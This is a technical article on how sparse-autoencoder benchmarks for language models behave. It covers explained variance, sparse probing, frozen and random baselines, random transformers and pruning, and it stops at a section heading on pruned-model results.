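In real models, the variance of activations can be spread very unevenly across directions. Massive activations are unusually large values in a few entries of the activation vector, often at particular token positions. Researchers have linked them to attention sinks, tokens that attract attention from other tokens largely regardless of content. Delisle and Tan trained TopK autoencoders with 64 active latents on middle layers of ten models. In these layers, the first principal component, the direction with the most variance, accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the total variance.

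Let $\rho$ be this direction's share of the variance, and let $U = 1 - \text{EV}$ be the unexplained fraction. Because squared error adds up over perpendicular directions,

$$U_{\text{total}} = \rho\, U_{\text{first}} + (1-\rho)\, U_{\text{rest}}.$$

The autoencoders reconstructed the first component almost perfectly, so the first term is negligible and $U_{\text{rest}} \approx U_{\text{total}}/(1-\rho)$. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33.0% of the variance outside the first component unexplained. That unexplained fraction is about 890 times the fraction for the total variance.

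The effect is smaller in Gemma-2-2B, where the first component held 78% of the variance. The factor is still about 4.6, so if explained variance were 95%, about 23% of the variance in the other directions would be unexplained. Most of what a probe might look for is probably in those directions. A concept represented there could be lost from the code with hardly any effect on explained variance.

A dominant direction can also give a useful code a low reconstruction score. In GPT-2, the first component held 97% of the variance. An autoencoder that lost that component and reconstructed everything else perfectly would explain only 3% of the variance, but a probe for any concept outside that direction would be unaffected. The loss would probably do more harm to the model's own predictions, since Delisle and Tan cite evidence that removing individual weights that produce massive activations can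 severely degrade them.

How much this affects a benchmark depends on which tokens the benchmark includes. When Delisle and Tan left out the first position of each text, the first component's share in Llama-3.1-8B fell from 97% to 3%, but in Qwen-2.5-7B it remained at 99.7%. SAEBench leaves out the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text, which should help in models like Llama. A more general remedy is to report explained variance separately for the directions outside the first component.

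### What refitting conceals

Standard benchmarks use refitted probes, which hide any change in the latents that new weights can undo.

Suppose that something rescales and shifts each latent, so that at every token $z_i' = c_i z_i + t_i$ with $c_i \neq 0$. Mean pooling gives $\bar z_i' = c_i \bar z_i + t_i$. The old probe's score can then be written in terms of the new latents:

$$b + \sum_{i \in S} w_i \bar z_i \;=\; \Big(b - \sum_{i \in S} \frac{w_i t_i}{c_i}\Big) + \sum_{i \in S} \frac{w_i}{c_i}\, \bar z_i'.$$

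The right-hand side is another linear classifier, with weights $w_i/c_i$ and a different intercept, and it gives every text the same probability as before. An unpenalised logistic regression on the same latents will find this classifier, so accuracy does not change.

With the old decoder in place, however, the reconstruction becomes

$$\hat{x}' = \hat{x} + \sum_i \big[(c_i - 1)\,z_i + t_i\big]\, v_i.$$

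In the simplest case, the original reconstruction was perfect, $b_{\text{dec}}$ is the mean activation, there are no shifts and every $c_i$ equals $c$. The error is then $(1-c)^2$ times the total variance. Halving the latent values lowers explained variance from 1 to 0.75, and tripling them lowers it to −3. The refitted probe scores the same in all three cases. Reordering the latents doesn't change its score either, because the ranking selects the same latents under their new indices.

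In practice, refitting does not fully compensate for rescaling, because a penalty on large weights depends on scale. If every latent shrinks to a tenth of its size, the same predictions need weights ten times as large, which makes an $L_1$ penalty ten times larger and a penalty on squared weights a hundred times larger. With $\lambda$ fixed, the new fit will have smaller weights than these, and some texts near the threshold may be classified differently. Choosing the penalty on validation data, as in sae-probes, compensates for much of this. The AUC of a one-latent probe depends on the sign of its weight but not the size, so a penalty changes the AUC only if it drives the weight to zero.

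The difference-of-means ranking also depends on scale, as in the earlier example with latent 3. Shifting the latents' activations or multiplying them all by the same factor doesn't change the ranking, but multiplying them by different factors can. Before fine-tuning, Yin and colleagues divide each decoder column by its length and multiply the latent's encoder weights by the same number. This leaves the reconstruction unchanged but can reorder the latents. Suppose two latents have mean differences of 1.0 and 1.3, and their decoder columns have lengths of 0.74 and 0.45. After the adjustment, their mean differences are 0.74 and about 0.59, so the first now ranks above the second.

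Refitting can also hide the loss of a particular latent. If the best latent for French stops working and another latent separates the classes almost as well, accuracy at $k=1$ falls only by the difference between the two. Two autoencoders can therefore score equally without containing the same latent for the concept. In five models, Delisle and Tan compared autoencoders that differed only in their random starting point and training order. Only 47–63% of latents had a close match in another run, defined as a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 between decoder columns.

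A fixed probe reveals changes that refitting hides, because the evaluator fits it once and keeps the same latents, weights and intercept after the change. The one-latent probe in the earlier example had a threshold of about 1.2 and classified seven of eight texts correctly. Dividing latent 1 by four gives the four French texts values of 1, 0.75, 1.25 and 0. Only text C still exceeds the threshold, so the fixed probe's accuracy drops to 5/8, while a refitted probe would get 7/8 again by multiplying its weight by four. The fixed probe's AUC stays at 0.844 because the texts are still in the same order, so accuracy is the better measure for detecting a change of scale. If someone reorders the latents, the fixed probe uses an arbitrary latent and usually does about as well as guessing.

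If a fixed probe fails but a refitted one succeeds, this indicates that the concept is still easy to find, but in different latents or on a different scale. That matters to anyone who has labelled a latent by hand or built a monitor on it. The result is harder to interpret when the model itself has changed, for example through pruning. If both probes succeed, the original latents still work. Neither result is evidence about the decoder, because neither probe uses it.

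### Errors in everything the model reads

Functional metrics use the decoder and need no labels. They are sensitive to errors in any direction that affects the later layers, whereas a probe tests only one concept.

Let $e = \hat{x} - x$ be the reconstruction error at one token. If it is small, the KL divergence for the next-token prediction is approximately

$$D_{\text{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, e^{\top} G\, e = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_i g_i\,(q_i \cdot e)^2.$$

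The matrix $G$ describes how strongly the predicted distribution responds to small changes in the activation. The $q_i$ are perpendicular directions, and $g_i$ is the sensitivity along each of them. A direction that the later layers ignore has $g_i = 0$. None of the terms can be negative, so errors in different directions add up and never cancel. (The formula leaves out the effect on later tokens, which depend on the same activation through attention.)

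Suppose the later layers respond to 1,000 directions, including the $u$ of the illustration above, and the reconstruction adds independent Gaussian noise with a variance of 0.1 in each. If each error raises the loss by 0.001 nats on average, the total increase is 1 nat, which is serious. For a classifier for $y$ applied to the reconstruction, the noise variance along $u$ rises only from 1 to 1.1, so accuracy falls from 97.7% to $\Phi(2/\sqrt{1.1}) \approx 97.2\%$. A test set of 1,000 texts might well be too small to reveal that drop of half a percentage point. If the damage arose in the decoder, the accuracy of a probe on the latents might not change at all.

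A model needs information about grammar, topic, formatting, earlier names and much else to predict ordinary text, and the average loss reflects errors in all of it. A probe for French needs almost none of this information. Even SAEBench's full set of tasks covers only a few kinds of concept.

Some latents in Delisle and Tan's autoencoders matter a great deal to a functional metric but probably very little to most probes. TopK training often represents the dominant direction with several latents that each point partly along it and whose remaining components cancel out. Delisle and Tan call these tiles. Each model had between 38 and 106 of them, about 1% of the latents in use. Removing one tile breaks the cancellation and leaves an error in other directions. Delisle and Tan tested the 50 latents whose removal did the most damage, which were largely tiles in the worst-affected models. In four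 models, removing only the part of a latent's contribution outside the dominant direction reproduced 88–100% of the damage from removing the whole latent. In GPT-2, removing a single latent could raise perplexity, the exponential of the cross-entropy, by 17%, but a k-sparse probe that did not use that latent would make exactly the same predictions as before.

### Comparisons between trained autoencoders

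For these reasons, probe accuracy and reconstruction can differ. Such cases appear in comparisons between trained autoencoders, though the differences in probe accuracy are often small.

In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues trained seven architectures on the same data and compared them at similar levels of sparsity. On Gemma-2-2B, with about 65,000 latents and fewer than 100 of them active, BatchTopK had the best trade-off between sparsity and loss recovered. TopK, JumpReLU and Gated autoencoders came next, then Matryoshka, with P-anneal and ReLU last. (Gated autoencoders decide separately whether a latent is active and how strongly, and P-anneal gradually changes the sparsity penalty during training.) But Matryoshka had the best scores for sparse probing, absorption, SCR, TPP and RAVEL, especially with 40 to 200 active latents.

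Matryoshka's nested loss plausibly explains how probing can succeed when reconstruction is worse. Training on partial reconstructions probably makes the full reconstruction somewhat less accurate, but it also discourages absorption, so a one-latent probe for a general concept misses fewer positives.

Matryoshka's lead in sparse probing is small. In an online summary of the results, Karvonen and colleagues describe it as only near best on that metric and note that its advantages may shrink or disappear in smaller autoencoders. All the architectures scored within a narrow range, and Matryoshka was often no better than the rest above 200 active latents.

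ReLU autoencoders had the worst loss recovered of the seven, yet at the 65,000-latent size, those with more than 200 active latents had the best one-latent probing scores. Shrinkage may account for part of this, since it damages the reconstruction but a refitted probe can largely correct for it by using larger weights. This would explain why poor reconstruction need not hurt the probe, but not why ReLU scored best.

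Yin and colleagues improved reconstruction in existing autoencoders and then checked whether probe accuracy had changed. They replaced the encoder's fixed nonlinear function with a trainable ratio of two polynomials, shared by all the latents, and fine-tuned the whole autoencoder while holding $L_0$ near its original value. One of the autoencoders they tested was a ReLU autoencoder on Pythia-160M, with 16,384 latents and about 160 active.

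| | Original | Rational |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error (× 100) | 2.12 | 1.38 |
| Increase in cross-entropy (nats) | 0.258 | 0.141 |
| Loss recovered | 96.5% | 98.1% |
| Latents ever active | 74.4% | 98.9% |
| Full-latent probe accuracy | 93.69% | 93.71% |

Reconstruction error fell by 35% and the increase in cross-entropy shrank by 45%, but mean probe accuracy on eight datasets rose by only 0.02 percentage points. The changes in accuracy on individual datasets ranged from −0.14 to +0.28 points, which Yin and colleagues consider comparable to the noise between random seeds.

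A control experiment on a smaller ReLU autoencoder suggests why. Fine-tuning it with the nonlinear function frozen lowered the error only from 2.60 to 2.54, while training the function too lowered it to 1.69. Most of the gain therefore came from converting the encoder's outputs into latent values better. The learned function had a smooth jump near zero, which counteracts shrinkage. A linear classifier's weights can already make much of that correction, so the learned function could improve its accuracy only a little.

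Yin and colleagues present this as a check that better reconstruction did not lower probe accuracy, and they do not claim that the latents became more interpretable. The probe could use all 16,384 latents, so its accuracy is evidence that a concept is present in the code, but not that it is localised in particular latents. The share of latents that were ever active rose by about 24 percentage points, so the code changed considerably. A concept could have moved from one latent to several without changing the probe's accuracy.

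### Larger dictionaries

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, varied the number of latents while keeping sparsity roughly constant. They trained eight autoencoders on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents and an average of 35 to 44 active. Reconstruction improved with each increase in size, with squared error falling from 2.72 to 1.14 overall and loss recovered rising from 0.915 to 0.980. The accuracy of one-latent probes did not improve consistently, and they describe its relationship with size across eight datasets as "complex and dataset dependent". TPP generally got worse as the number of latents grew, though not at every step.

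Leask and colleagues found that some of the extra latents in a larger autoencoder capture information that a smaller one missed. For example, the larger autoencoder, with 1,536 latents, had one for the phrase "make sure", while the smaller autoencoder had nothing similar. On tokens where this latent was active, the smaller autoencoder's squared error was 3.29, compared with 2.70 elsewhere. A new latent like this should help a probe for the same concept.

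Other latents represent much the same information as before, in narrower pieces or new combinations. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with coloured shapes, which can be red, green or blue circles, squares or triangles. A small autoencoder might have six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, and would need two to represent each object. A larger one can have nine, one for each combination, and needs only one per object. Both reconstruct the objects perfectly, but the larger autoencoder's code is sparser.

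On a balanced dataset where the three shapes are equally common, a one-latent probe for "blue" reaches 100% accuracy with the small autoencoder, which has a "blue" latent. With the larger one, the best the probe can use is a latent such as "blue square", which fires on a third of the blue objects and never on non-blue ones. The probe then gets all the negatives and a third of the positives right, for an accuracy of 67%. It needs three latents to reach 100%. If the task were to detect blue squares, the larger autoencoder would do better at $k=1$, because its latent fits the concept exactly. The labels in a dataset may match the latents of a small autoencoder, a large one or neither, which could explain why the effect of size varied between datasets.

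### Perfect reconstruction without structure

Reconstruction can also succeed where few-latent probes fail. In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues compare sparse autoencoders with principal components, treating every component as a latent and keeping all of them. The components reconstruct the activation perfectly, but roughly as many latents are active as the activation has dimensions. Sparse autoencoders reconstruct less accurately but do better in the few-latent probing test.

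The infinitely wide lookup table, with a separate latent for every possible activation, is a more extreme case because its code is also perfectly sparse. Gao and colleagues call it "completely structure-less and uninteresting". Suppose an evaluator fits a probe for French to this code. Each French training text activates its own latents, which almost never fire on another text, so a one-latent probe can identify at most one or two of the training texts. On new texts its latent stays at zero, so accuracy on a balanced dataset is 50%.

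A full-latent probe would do no better. It could learn a weight for every latent that was active in training, but new French texts activate other latents, for which it has no trained weights, so it would not generalise to them. The code still contains the information, since the decoder can recover the activation exactly, so a classifier on $\hat{x}$ would do as well as one on $x$.

The probe Gao and colleagues use would give the opposite result, because it takes latent values from before TopK, where they are linear in the activation. If the encoder's directions fill the space as densely as the decoder's, one of them will lie arbitrarily close to the direction of the best linear classifier. The probe searches all latents, so it would find that one, and the lookup table would score as well as the best linear probe on the raw activations. The same effect helps finite sets of random directions,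 but to a lesser degree.

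## Why random and partly untrained features also score well

In a large enough set of random directions, one will usually separate two distinct classes better than guessing, even though none of the directions was learned from the model. Searching tens of thousands of latents for the best one therefore raises the probing score whether or not the autoencoder has learned anything. Researchers have measured this effect by leaving part of an autoencoder, or the whole language model, at random values.

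### The best of many random directions

Take the earlier two-class example, now with 2,304 dimensions and a stronger signal:

$$x = 5y\,u + \text{noise},$$

where $u$ is again the direction that separates the classes and the noise has a variance of 1 in every direction. The class means lie 10 noise standard deviations apart. A full probe, which can use $u$ itself, has an accuracy of $\Phi(5)$, or about three errors in ten million.

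If we project the activations onto a random direction whose cosine with $u$ is $c$, the means are only $10|c|$ apart but the noise is as large as before, so accuracy is $\Phi(5|c|)$. Across random directions, $c$ has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{2304} = 1/48 \approx 0.021$. A typical random direction has $|c| \approx 0.014$ and an accuracy of 53%.

Among 73,728 random directions, the largest $|c|$ is roughly the value that a random direction has a 1 in 73,728 chance of exceeding. For a normal distribution this is 4.35 standard deviations from zero, so $|c| \approx 4.35/48 \approx 0.09$. That direction alone gives an accuracy of $\Phi(0.45) \approx 67\%$. The best five directions are almost perpendicular to one another, so a probe that combines them gets about 83%.

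Accuracy depends much more on how far apart the classes are than on how many random directions there are to choose from. The best of 1,000 directions gives 63% accuracy, and the best of a million gives 70%. If the class means were only 2 standard deviations apart, a full probe would still get 84%, but the best of the 73,728 directions would get 54%, so picking the best random direction helps mainly with easy labels.

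Testing on held-out texts does not remove the effect, because the best random direction has a small component along $u$ and so works equally well on new texts. Held-out testing protects against latents that match the labels by chance in the training texts and nowhere else. Measuring the effect requires scoring random latents on the same task, much as older probing work used control tasks.

The calculation is an illustration, not a model of the experiments below. Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, evaluators pool latents over tokens after thresholding, and many of the partly random autoencoders have a trained encoder.

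### Freezing part of the autoencoder

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, ran this kind of comparison on language models. Alongside ordinary autoencoders, they trained frozen baselines, in which one component stays at or near its random starting values:

- With a frozen decoder, the decoder columns never change direction, and the encoder learns to work with them.
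- With a soft-frozen decoder, the columns can turn, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.
- With a frozen encoder, each latent's encoder direction stays random, and training adjusts only the activation threshold and the decoder.

For sparse probing, the frozen encoder is the strictest of these controls because the probe uses the encoder's latents and not the decoder. When only the decoder is frozen, the encoder can still learn. A frozen encoder's latents are random projections of the activation with a cutoff.

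The researchers trained autoencoders on residual-stream activations from layers 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, with 73,728 latents for Gemma and 131,072 for Llama. They trained each one on 500 million tokens of web text. The main experiments covered BatchTopK, JumpReLU and ReLU autoencoders at average sparsities ($L_0$) of 80, 115, 160, 225 and 320, and an appendix added TopK. The trained and frozen versions in each comparison had the same initialization, data order and hyperparameters. The researchers used the SAEBench test for probing.

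In the paper's headline figures, the frozen baselines score close to fully trained autoencoders: 0.69 against 0.72 on one-latent probing, 0.87 against 0.90 on automated interpretability, 0.73 against 0.72 on RAVEL, and 0.79 against 0.85 on explained variance. But no single baseline achieves all four scores. At layer 12, the probing score of 0.69 comes from a frozen decoder with an explained variance of only 0.57. The explained variance of 0.79 and the RAVEL score of 0.73 come from soft-frozen decoders, which score 0.66 to 0.67 on probing.

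The table gives each variant's scores for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B at $L_0 = 160$, averaged over three seeds. "Uniform" random directions were equally likely to point anywhere. "Matched" random directions were drawn from a Gaussian with the covariance of the real activations. This favours directions in which the activations vary most, so matched directions reflect something about the model even though they are random.

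| Variant | Random directions | BatchTopK: explained variance | BatchTopK: one-latent probe | JumpReLU: explained variance | JumpReLU: one-latent probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.852 | 0.704 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | uniform | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.789 | 0.672 |
| Frozen decoder | uniform | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.457 | 0.702 |
| Frozen decoder | matched | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.578 | 0.694 |
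| Frozen encoder | uniform | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.609 | 0.635 |
| Frozen encoder | matched | 0.112 | 0.609 | −0.017 | 0.652 |

The JumpReLU autoencoder with a uniform frozen decoder is the clearest case of poor reconstruction with almost unchanged probe accuracy. Its explained variance is 0.457 instead of 0.852, but its probe accuracy is 0.702 instead of 0.704. The JumpReLU autoencoder with a matched frozen encoder is a more extreme case. On average, it reconstructs slightly worse than always outputting the mean activation would, yet one of its latents still predicts the labels with 65% accuracy.

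Among the baselines, better reconstruction does not reliably come with higher probing accuracy either. At layer 12, soft-frozen decoders reconstruct much better than frozen decoders but score lower on probing. At layer 19, they do better on both.

Unlike sparse probing, RAVEL uses the decoder, and it separates these variants more clearly at layer 12. Using a matched frozen decoder lowers the BatchTopK autoencoder's RAVEL score from 0.720 to 0.554, but lowers its one-latent probe accuracy only from 0.721 to 0.692. In the other two layers, RAVEL scores have little room to differ. In Llama-3-8B, one JumpReLU baseline collapsed, with an explained variance of zero and a probe accuracy of exactly 0.5, yet it still scored 0.485 on RAVEL, compared with 0.527 for full training.

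In automated interpretability, a language model describes a latent from texts that activate it, and a second copy uses the description to predict which of 100 other texts will also activate it. The soft-frozen BatchTopK autoencoder averages 0.88 on this test, where guessing would score 0.5. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents score above 0.7. Some of the higher-scoring ones have recognisable themes, such as measurements and quantities.

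### Gaps between trained and frozen autoencoders

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that a large dictionary can inflate probing scores by itself, since some of its tens of thousands of latents will correlate with a concept by chance. This is plausible, but their language-model experiments all used 32 latents per dimension, so they do not isolate the effect of size. Size also seems to be only part of the explanation. In Karvonen and colleagues' baseline, the single best residual-stream entry scores 0.65 at the same layer of Gemma-2-2B, with only 2,304 entries to choose from. The uniform frozen encoders score 0.64 with 32 times as many directions available. Many of the labels may be easy enough that even a small pool reaches this level.

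If random directions can reach about 0.64, training can add much less than a comparison with 0.5 suggests. Full training raises BatchTopK from 0.638 to 0.721, and the matched version with a frozen decoder achieves about two-thirds of that gain. That version's encoder was trained, so its gain may reflect real learning. Korznikov and colleagues hypothesise that the encoder learns to pick good combinations from a large random dictionary, but they don't claim to have confirmed this.

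The researchers compared each of the five frozen variants with full training, for two architectures in three layers, or 30 comparisons in all. Full training was significantly better in all 30 for explained variance, 21 for one-latent probing and 20 for RAVEL. The paper describes the baselines as matching full training, which is too strong for most of the individual probing comparisons.

The non-significant comparisons do not establish equal accuracy either, because each uses only three seeds. For the fully trained JumpReLU autoencoder at layer 12, probe accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.031 across seeds, so a true advantage of several percentage points could easily appear as the observed difference of 0.002. The headline gap of 0.03 on BatchTopK is also just below 0.035, the smallest difference that *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* treats as reliable between two single runs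 of this test.

The gaps are larger at layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, where the fully trained autoencoders score 0.806 (BatchTopK) and 0.813 (JumpReLU), while the best frozen variants score 0.758 and 0.736. Even this comparison slightly favors the frozen variants, because it uses the best of five, chosen after the scores were known.

Full training also tends to have a larger advantage when the probe can use more latents. At layer 12, the JumpReLU autoencoder with a uniform frozen decoder almost ties with the fully trained one when the probe uses one latent, but with five latents it scores 0.771 against 0.843. In five of the six combinations of architecture and layer, the best baseline is further behind full training at $k=5$ than at $k=1$.

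Korznikov and colleagues use the five-latent results to answer the objection that autoencoders might represent concepts in groups of latents instead of one at a time. They consider the relative gaps of 3–8% too small to support even this weaker view. But random latents already score well above zero, so a relative gap in the raw score understates the difference. For BatchTopK at layer 12, the five-latent score is 0.731 for the frozen encoder, 0.797 for the best baseline and 0.849 for full training. The best baseline is 6% below full training, but it lacks about 44% of full training's improvement over the frozen encoder.

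The experiments are much stronger evidence about the benchmark than about the latents. If a random baseline and a trained autoencoder both score 0.70, the test doesn't distinguish them, but the trained latents may still correspond to real features. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a critique of evaluation methods rather than a verdict on sparse autoencoders. They recommend that anyone proposing a new architecture also train the frozen baselines and report the gap on each metric, with several seeds where possible.

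### How random a soft-frozen decoder is

Korznikov and colleagues introduced the soft-frozen decoder because they suspected that autoencoders reach good reconstruction mostly by slightly adjusting random directions. They had observed that after 5% of training, a JumpReLU autoencoder already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, and most of its decoder columns had barely turned from their random starting directions.

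They support this with a probability bound. Take an arbitrary feature direction in 2,304 dimensions. The chance that at least one of 73,728 random columns starts within a cosine of 0.8 of it is at most

$$73{,}728 \times e^{-2304 \times 0.8^2/2} < 10^{-315}.$$

So a soft-frozen column can almost certainly never point exactly along a given feature. From this, the paper infers that the baseline's good scores must come from combining nearly fixed random directions.

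The bound is correct, but a column can become useful without pointing exactly along a feature. Let $r$ be a column's starting direction and $f$ a feature direction perpendicular to it. The vector

$$v = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,f$$

has length one and a cosine of 0.8 with $r$, so the constraint permits it. Its cosine with $f$ is 0.6, far above the 0.09 of the best random direction. In the two-class illustration, projecting onto $v$ would give an accuracy of $\Phi(3) \approx 99.9\%$. A cosine of 0.8 allows a turn of 37°, which is a lot in a space where random directions are almost all perpendicular. Good performance from a soft-frozen decoder is therefore compatible with considerable learning.

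Raising the soft-frozen decoder's minimum cosine from 0.8 to 0.95 lowers the largest cosine that a column can reach with a perpendicular feature from 0.6 to about 0.31. With BatchTopK at layer 12, this change reduces explained variance from 0.785 to 0.691 and RAVEL from 0.728 to 0.681, but one-latent probing only from 0.659 to 0.637. The frozen encoder also scores about 0.637, so probing accuracy may have had little further to fall. Most of the drop from full training's 0.721 had already occurred at the loosest constraint.

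Comparing decoders trained from different random starts also tests whether training finds more than random directions. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* compares the similarity of such decoders with that of random dictionaries. In runs with limited compute, reconstruction can appear to have converged while the decoders' similarity is still within 1.5% of the random level. But in Delisle and Tan's comparison of training runs, roughly half of the latents had a close match in another run, which would almost never happen between random directions in spaces of this size. Training can evidently find reproducible directions, but these need not be features of the model.

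### Recovering known features

Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on synthetic data with known features. They generated 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions and built each activation from an average of 20 active features. The autoencoders matched the data, with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active latents per activation. They counted a feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with some decoder column was above 0.8.

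When all features were equally common, BatchTopK and JumpReLU explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of 3,200 features. In a more realistic version, where some features were far more common than others, they explained about 71% of the variance. JumpReLU recovered 225 features (7%) and BatchTopK recovered 297 (9%), almost all of them among the most common. Three of the study's four architectures recovered 7–9% of the features, and TopK recovered more.

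These autoencoders learned to approximate activations without learning most of the directions that generated them. The experiment did not include sparse probing, so it does not show how a probe would score on these latents.

The test is also hard. Two random directions in 100 dimensions have a typical cosine of about 0.1. If 20 features of equal strength are active, the other 19 add interference of about $\sqrt{19} \times 0.1 \approx 0.44$ to a measurement along any one of them, against a true signal of 1. With 160 active features in 2,304 dimensions, the same calculation gives 0.26. Korznikov and colleagues argue that a more realistic setup would only be harder because real features are correlated, but this simple comparison suggests that their synthetic data has more interference than a real model would.

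They repeated the test on SynthSAEBench's more structured data. There, each true feature is scored by its highest cosine similarity with any learned column, and the scores are averaged. With 20 active latents, TopK scored 0.64, JumpReLU 0.44, BatchTopK 0.32 and Matryoshka 0.31. Ranking the architectures by explained variance gave the same order, from 0.90 for TopK to 0.77 for Matryoshka, though high explained variance does not guarantee that the true features are recovered.

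Korznikov and colleagues think TopK's better recovery is an artefact of the simplified synthetic data, since frozen TopK baselines are competitive with trained ones on real activations. But that comparison relies on the same metrics that the paper criticises for failing to distinguish learned features from random ones, so a near-tie can't show that trained TopK latents are wrong.

### Autoencoders trained on random models

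In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model instead of the autoencoder. They fully trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Some of these models were trained, some had their initial, untrained weights, and others had new random weights drawn to match the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix. One randomised version kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input. As a control, they fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token, so that the same word had a different representation every time.

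In the main interpretability test, a language model reads a description of a latent and text with some tokens marked, then judges whether the marks show where the latent is active. In Pythia-6.9B, the results for trained and randomised models overlapped, while the noise control was near chance. The randomised models scored relatively lower at small sizes such as Pythia-70M. Their explained variance and the cosine similarity between their activations and reconstructions were also generally closer to the trained model's values than to the control's.

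Heap and colleagues also measured loss recovered and the size of the latents' values. They did not test sparse probing, SCR, TPP or RAVEL, so their results are only indirect evidence about probes.

There is a simple reason for an autoencoder to find sparse structure in a random network. If the input is a weighted sum of a few directions, $x = Dz$, multiplying by a weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z,$$

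which uses the same sparse $z$ with different directions. Text is sparse in this sense, since any one word is absent from most positions. In small experiments, random networks with a nonlinearity also seemed to make some inputs sparser. The researchers leave open whether random language models mostly preserve structure in the text or add to it.

Heap and colleagues did find another measurement that separated trained from random models: the entropy of each latent's activation over different tokens. This entropy is low if the latent fires on one word and high if it fires on many. It rose in later layers of the trained models but stayed low in the randomised models, because many of their latents responded to only one or a few tokens. Only the trained model had latents that fired on many different tokens and still matched their descriptions. An average interpretability score doesn't show this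 difference, because a latent that fires on one word is very easy to describe.

Commenters in *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, an online discussion of the paper, made the same point. One blamed the evaluation methods and would "strongly bet" that latents from random models are much worse in quality. Another cited a 2023 Anthropic experiment on a one-layer model with random weights, in which researchers found many single-token latents but could make little sense of the others. Heap and colleagues themselves claim only that high average scores do not show that an autoencoder has found something the model learned.

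Single-token latents could also do well on a sparse probe. Suppose a latent fires only on the French word "les". Its average over a text of 128 tokens will be above zero for many French texts and almost no English ones, so a one-latent probe could identify French quite accurately. The same would hold for a programming language with a distinctive keyword. An autoencoder can learn such a latent from a random model if the model represents each token consistently. The high accuracy of ordinary probes on the untrained Pythia-1B suggests this could happen, but it does not show that a few latents would be enough. Running the k-sparse probe on autoencoders from both the trained and untrained models would show how much of the score on each task depends on what the language model learned.

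## What happens to probes and reconstruction when the model changes

All the comparisons so far kept the language model fixed. Because training a new SAE takes a lot of compute, researchers often apply an existing one to a changed version of the model it was trained on, such as a compressed or further trained version. The changed model's activations differ from those the SAE learned to reconstruct, so reconstruction may get worse while a refitted probe still detects the concept. Training the SAE further may repair the reconstruction without making any one latent represent the concept again.

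Suchit Gupte and co-authors at Ohio State University have studied this twice on compressed models, in 2025 and 2026, and once on models trained repeatedly on their own output.

### How far pruning moves the activations

Pruning compresses a model by setting many of its weights to zero. Take a layer that multiplies its input $x_{\text{in}}$ by a weight matrix $W$. Pruning replaces $W$ with $W + \Delta W$, so the layer's output shifts by $\delta = \Delta W x_{\text{in}}$. Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, call the average squared length of this shift the perturbation energy:

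$$\varepsilon^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\|\Delta W x_{\text{in}}\|^2 = \operatorname{tr}(\Delta W\,\Sigma\,\Delta W^{\top}) = \sum_i \lambda_i \|\Delta W v_i\|^2.$$

Here $\Sigma = \mathbb{E}[x_{\text{in}}x_{\text{in}}^{\top}]$ describes how large the inputs are and how they vary together. The $v_i$ are its eigenvectors and the $\lambda_i$ are its eigenvalues. The trace, $\operatorname{tr}$, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The last form shows that a weight change has a larger effect when it acts on directions in which the inputs are usually large.

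The study compares three pruning methods, which differ in how much of $\Sigma$ they use. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights without using $\Sigma$. WANDA multiplies each weight by the typical size of its input and removes the weights with the smallest products. SparseGPT approximately minimises the energy, including the effect of correlations between inputs.

Suppose an output depends on two unrelated inputs, one with a typical size of 10 and a weight of 0.1, the other with a typical size of 1 and a weight of 0.2. Magnitude pruning removes the weight of 0.1, which causes an output error with energy $0.1^2 \times 10^2 = 1$. WANDA removes the other weight, which causes an error with energy 0.04. Correlations between inputs matter when several weights are removed together. If two inputs of size 1 both have weights of 0.1, WANDA's estimate of the error energy from removing both is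 0.02. The true energy is 0.04 if the inputs are always equal, because the errors add up, and zero if they are always opposite, because the errors cancel.

To connect this energy with the SAE, write $f(x)$ for the reconstruction of $x$ and $x' = x + \delta$ for the shifted activation. The new error is

$$x' - f(x') = \big(x - f(x)\big) + \delta + \big(f(x) - f(x')\big).$$

Assume that the SAE's output never moves more than $L$ times as far as its input. The last term is then at most $L\|\delta\|$ long. Adding the three lengths, squaring and averaging gives

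$$\mathbb{E}\,\|x' - f(x')\|^2 \le \big(\sqrt{E_0} + (1+L)\,\varepsilon\big)^2,$$

where $E_0$ is the average squared error before pruning. With $E_0 = 1$, $L = 1$ and $\varepsilon^2 = 0.25$, the error could rise to at most 4. It might rise much less, or even fall, since this is only an upper bound.

The assumption about $L$ holds for ReLU autoencoders but not for JumpReLU autoencoders, whose latents jump from zero to a positive value at the threshold. A tiny change in the input can therefore cause a large change in the output, so no finite $L$ satisfies the assumption. The main experiments used Gemma Scope autoencoders, which are JumpReLU, so the bound does not strictly apply to them. The bound also treats the activation as the output of one pruned layer, while the residual stream adds up the outputs of many layers.

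The bound also gives no information about individual concepts. In the earlier illustration with a total variance of 500, removing the component along $u$ would be a change with an energy of only 5, yet it would make any probe for the concept no better than guessing. Halving all the activations would be a change with an energy of 125, but an unpenalised probe refitted to them would do as well as before.

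### Results on pruned models

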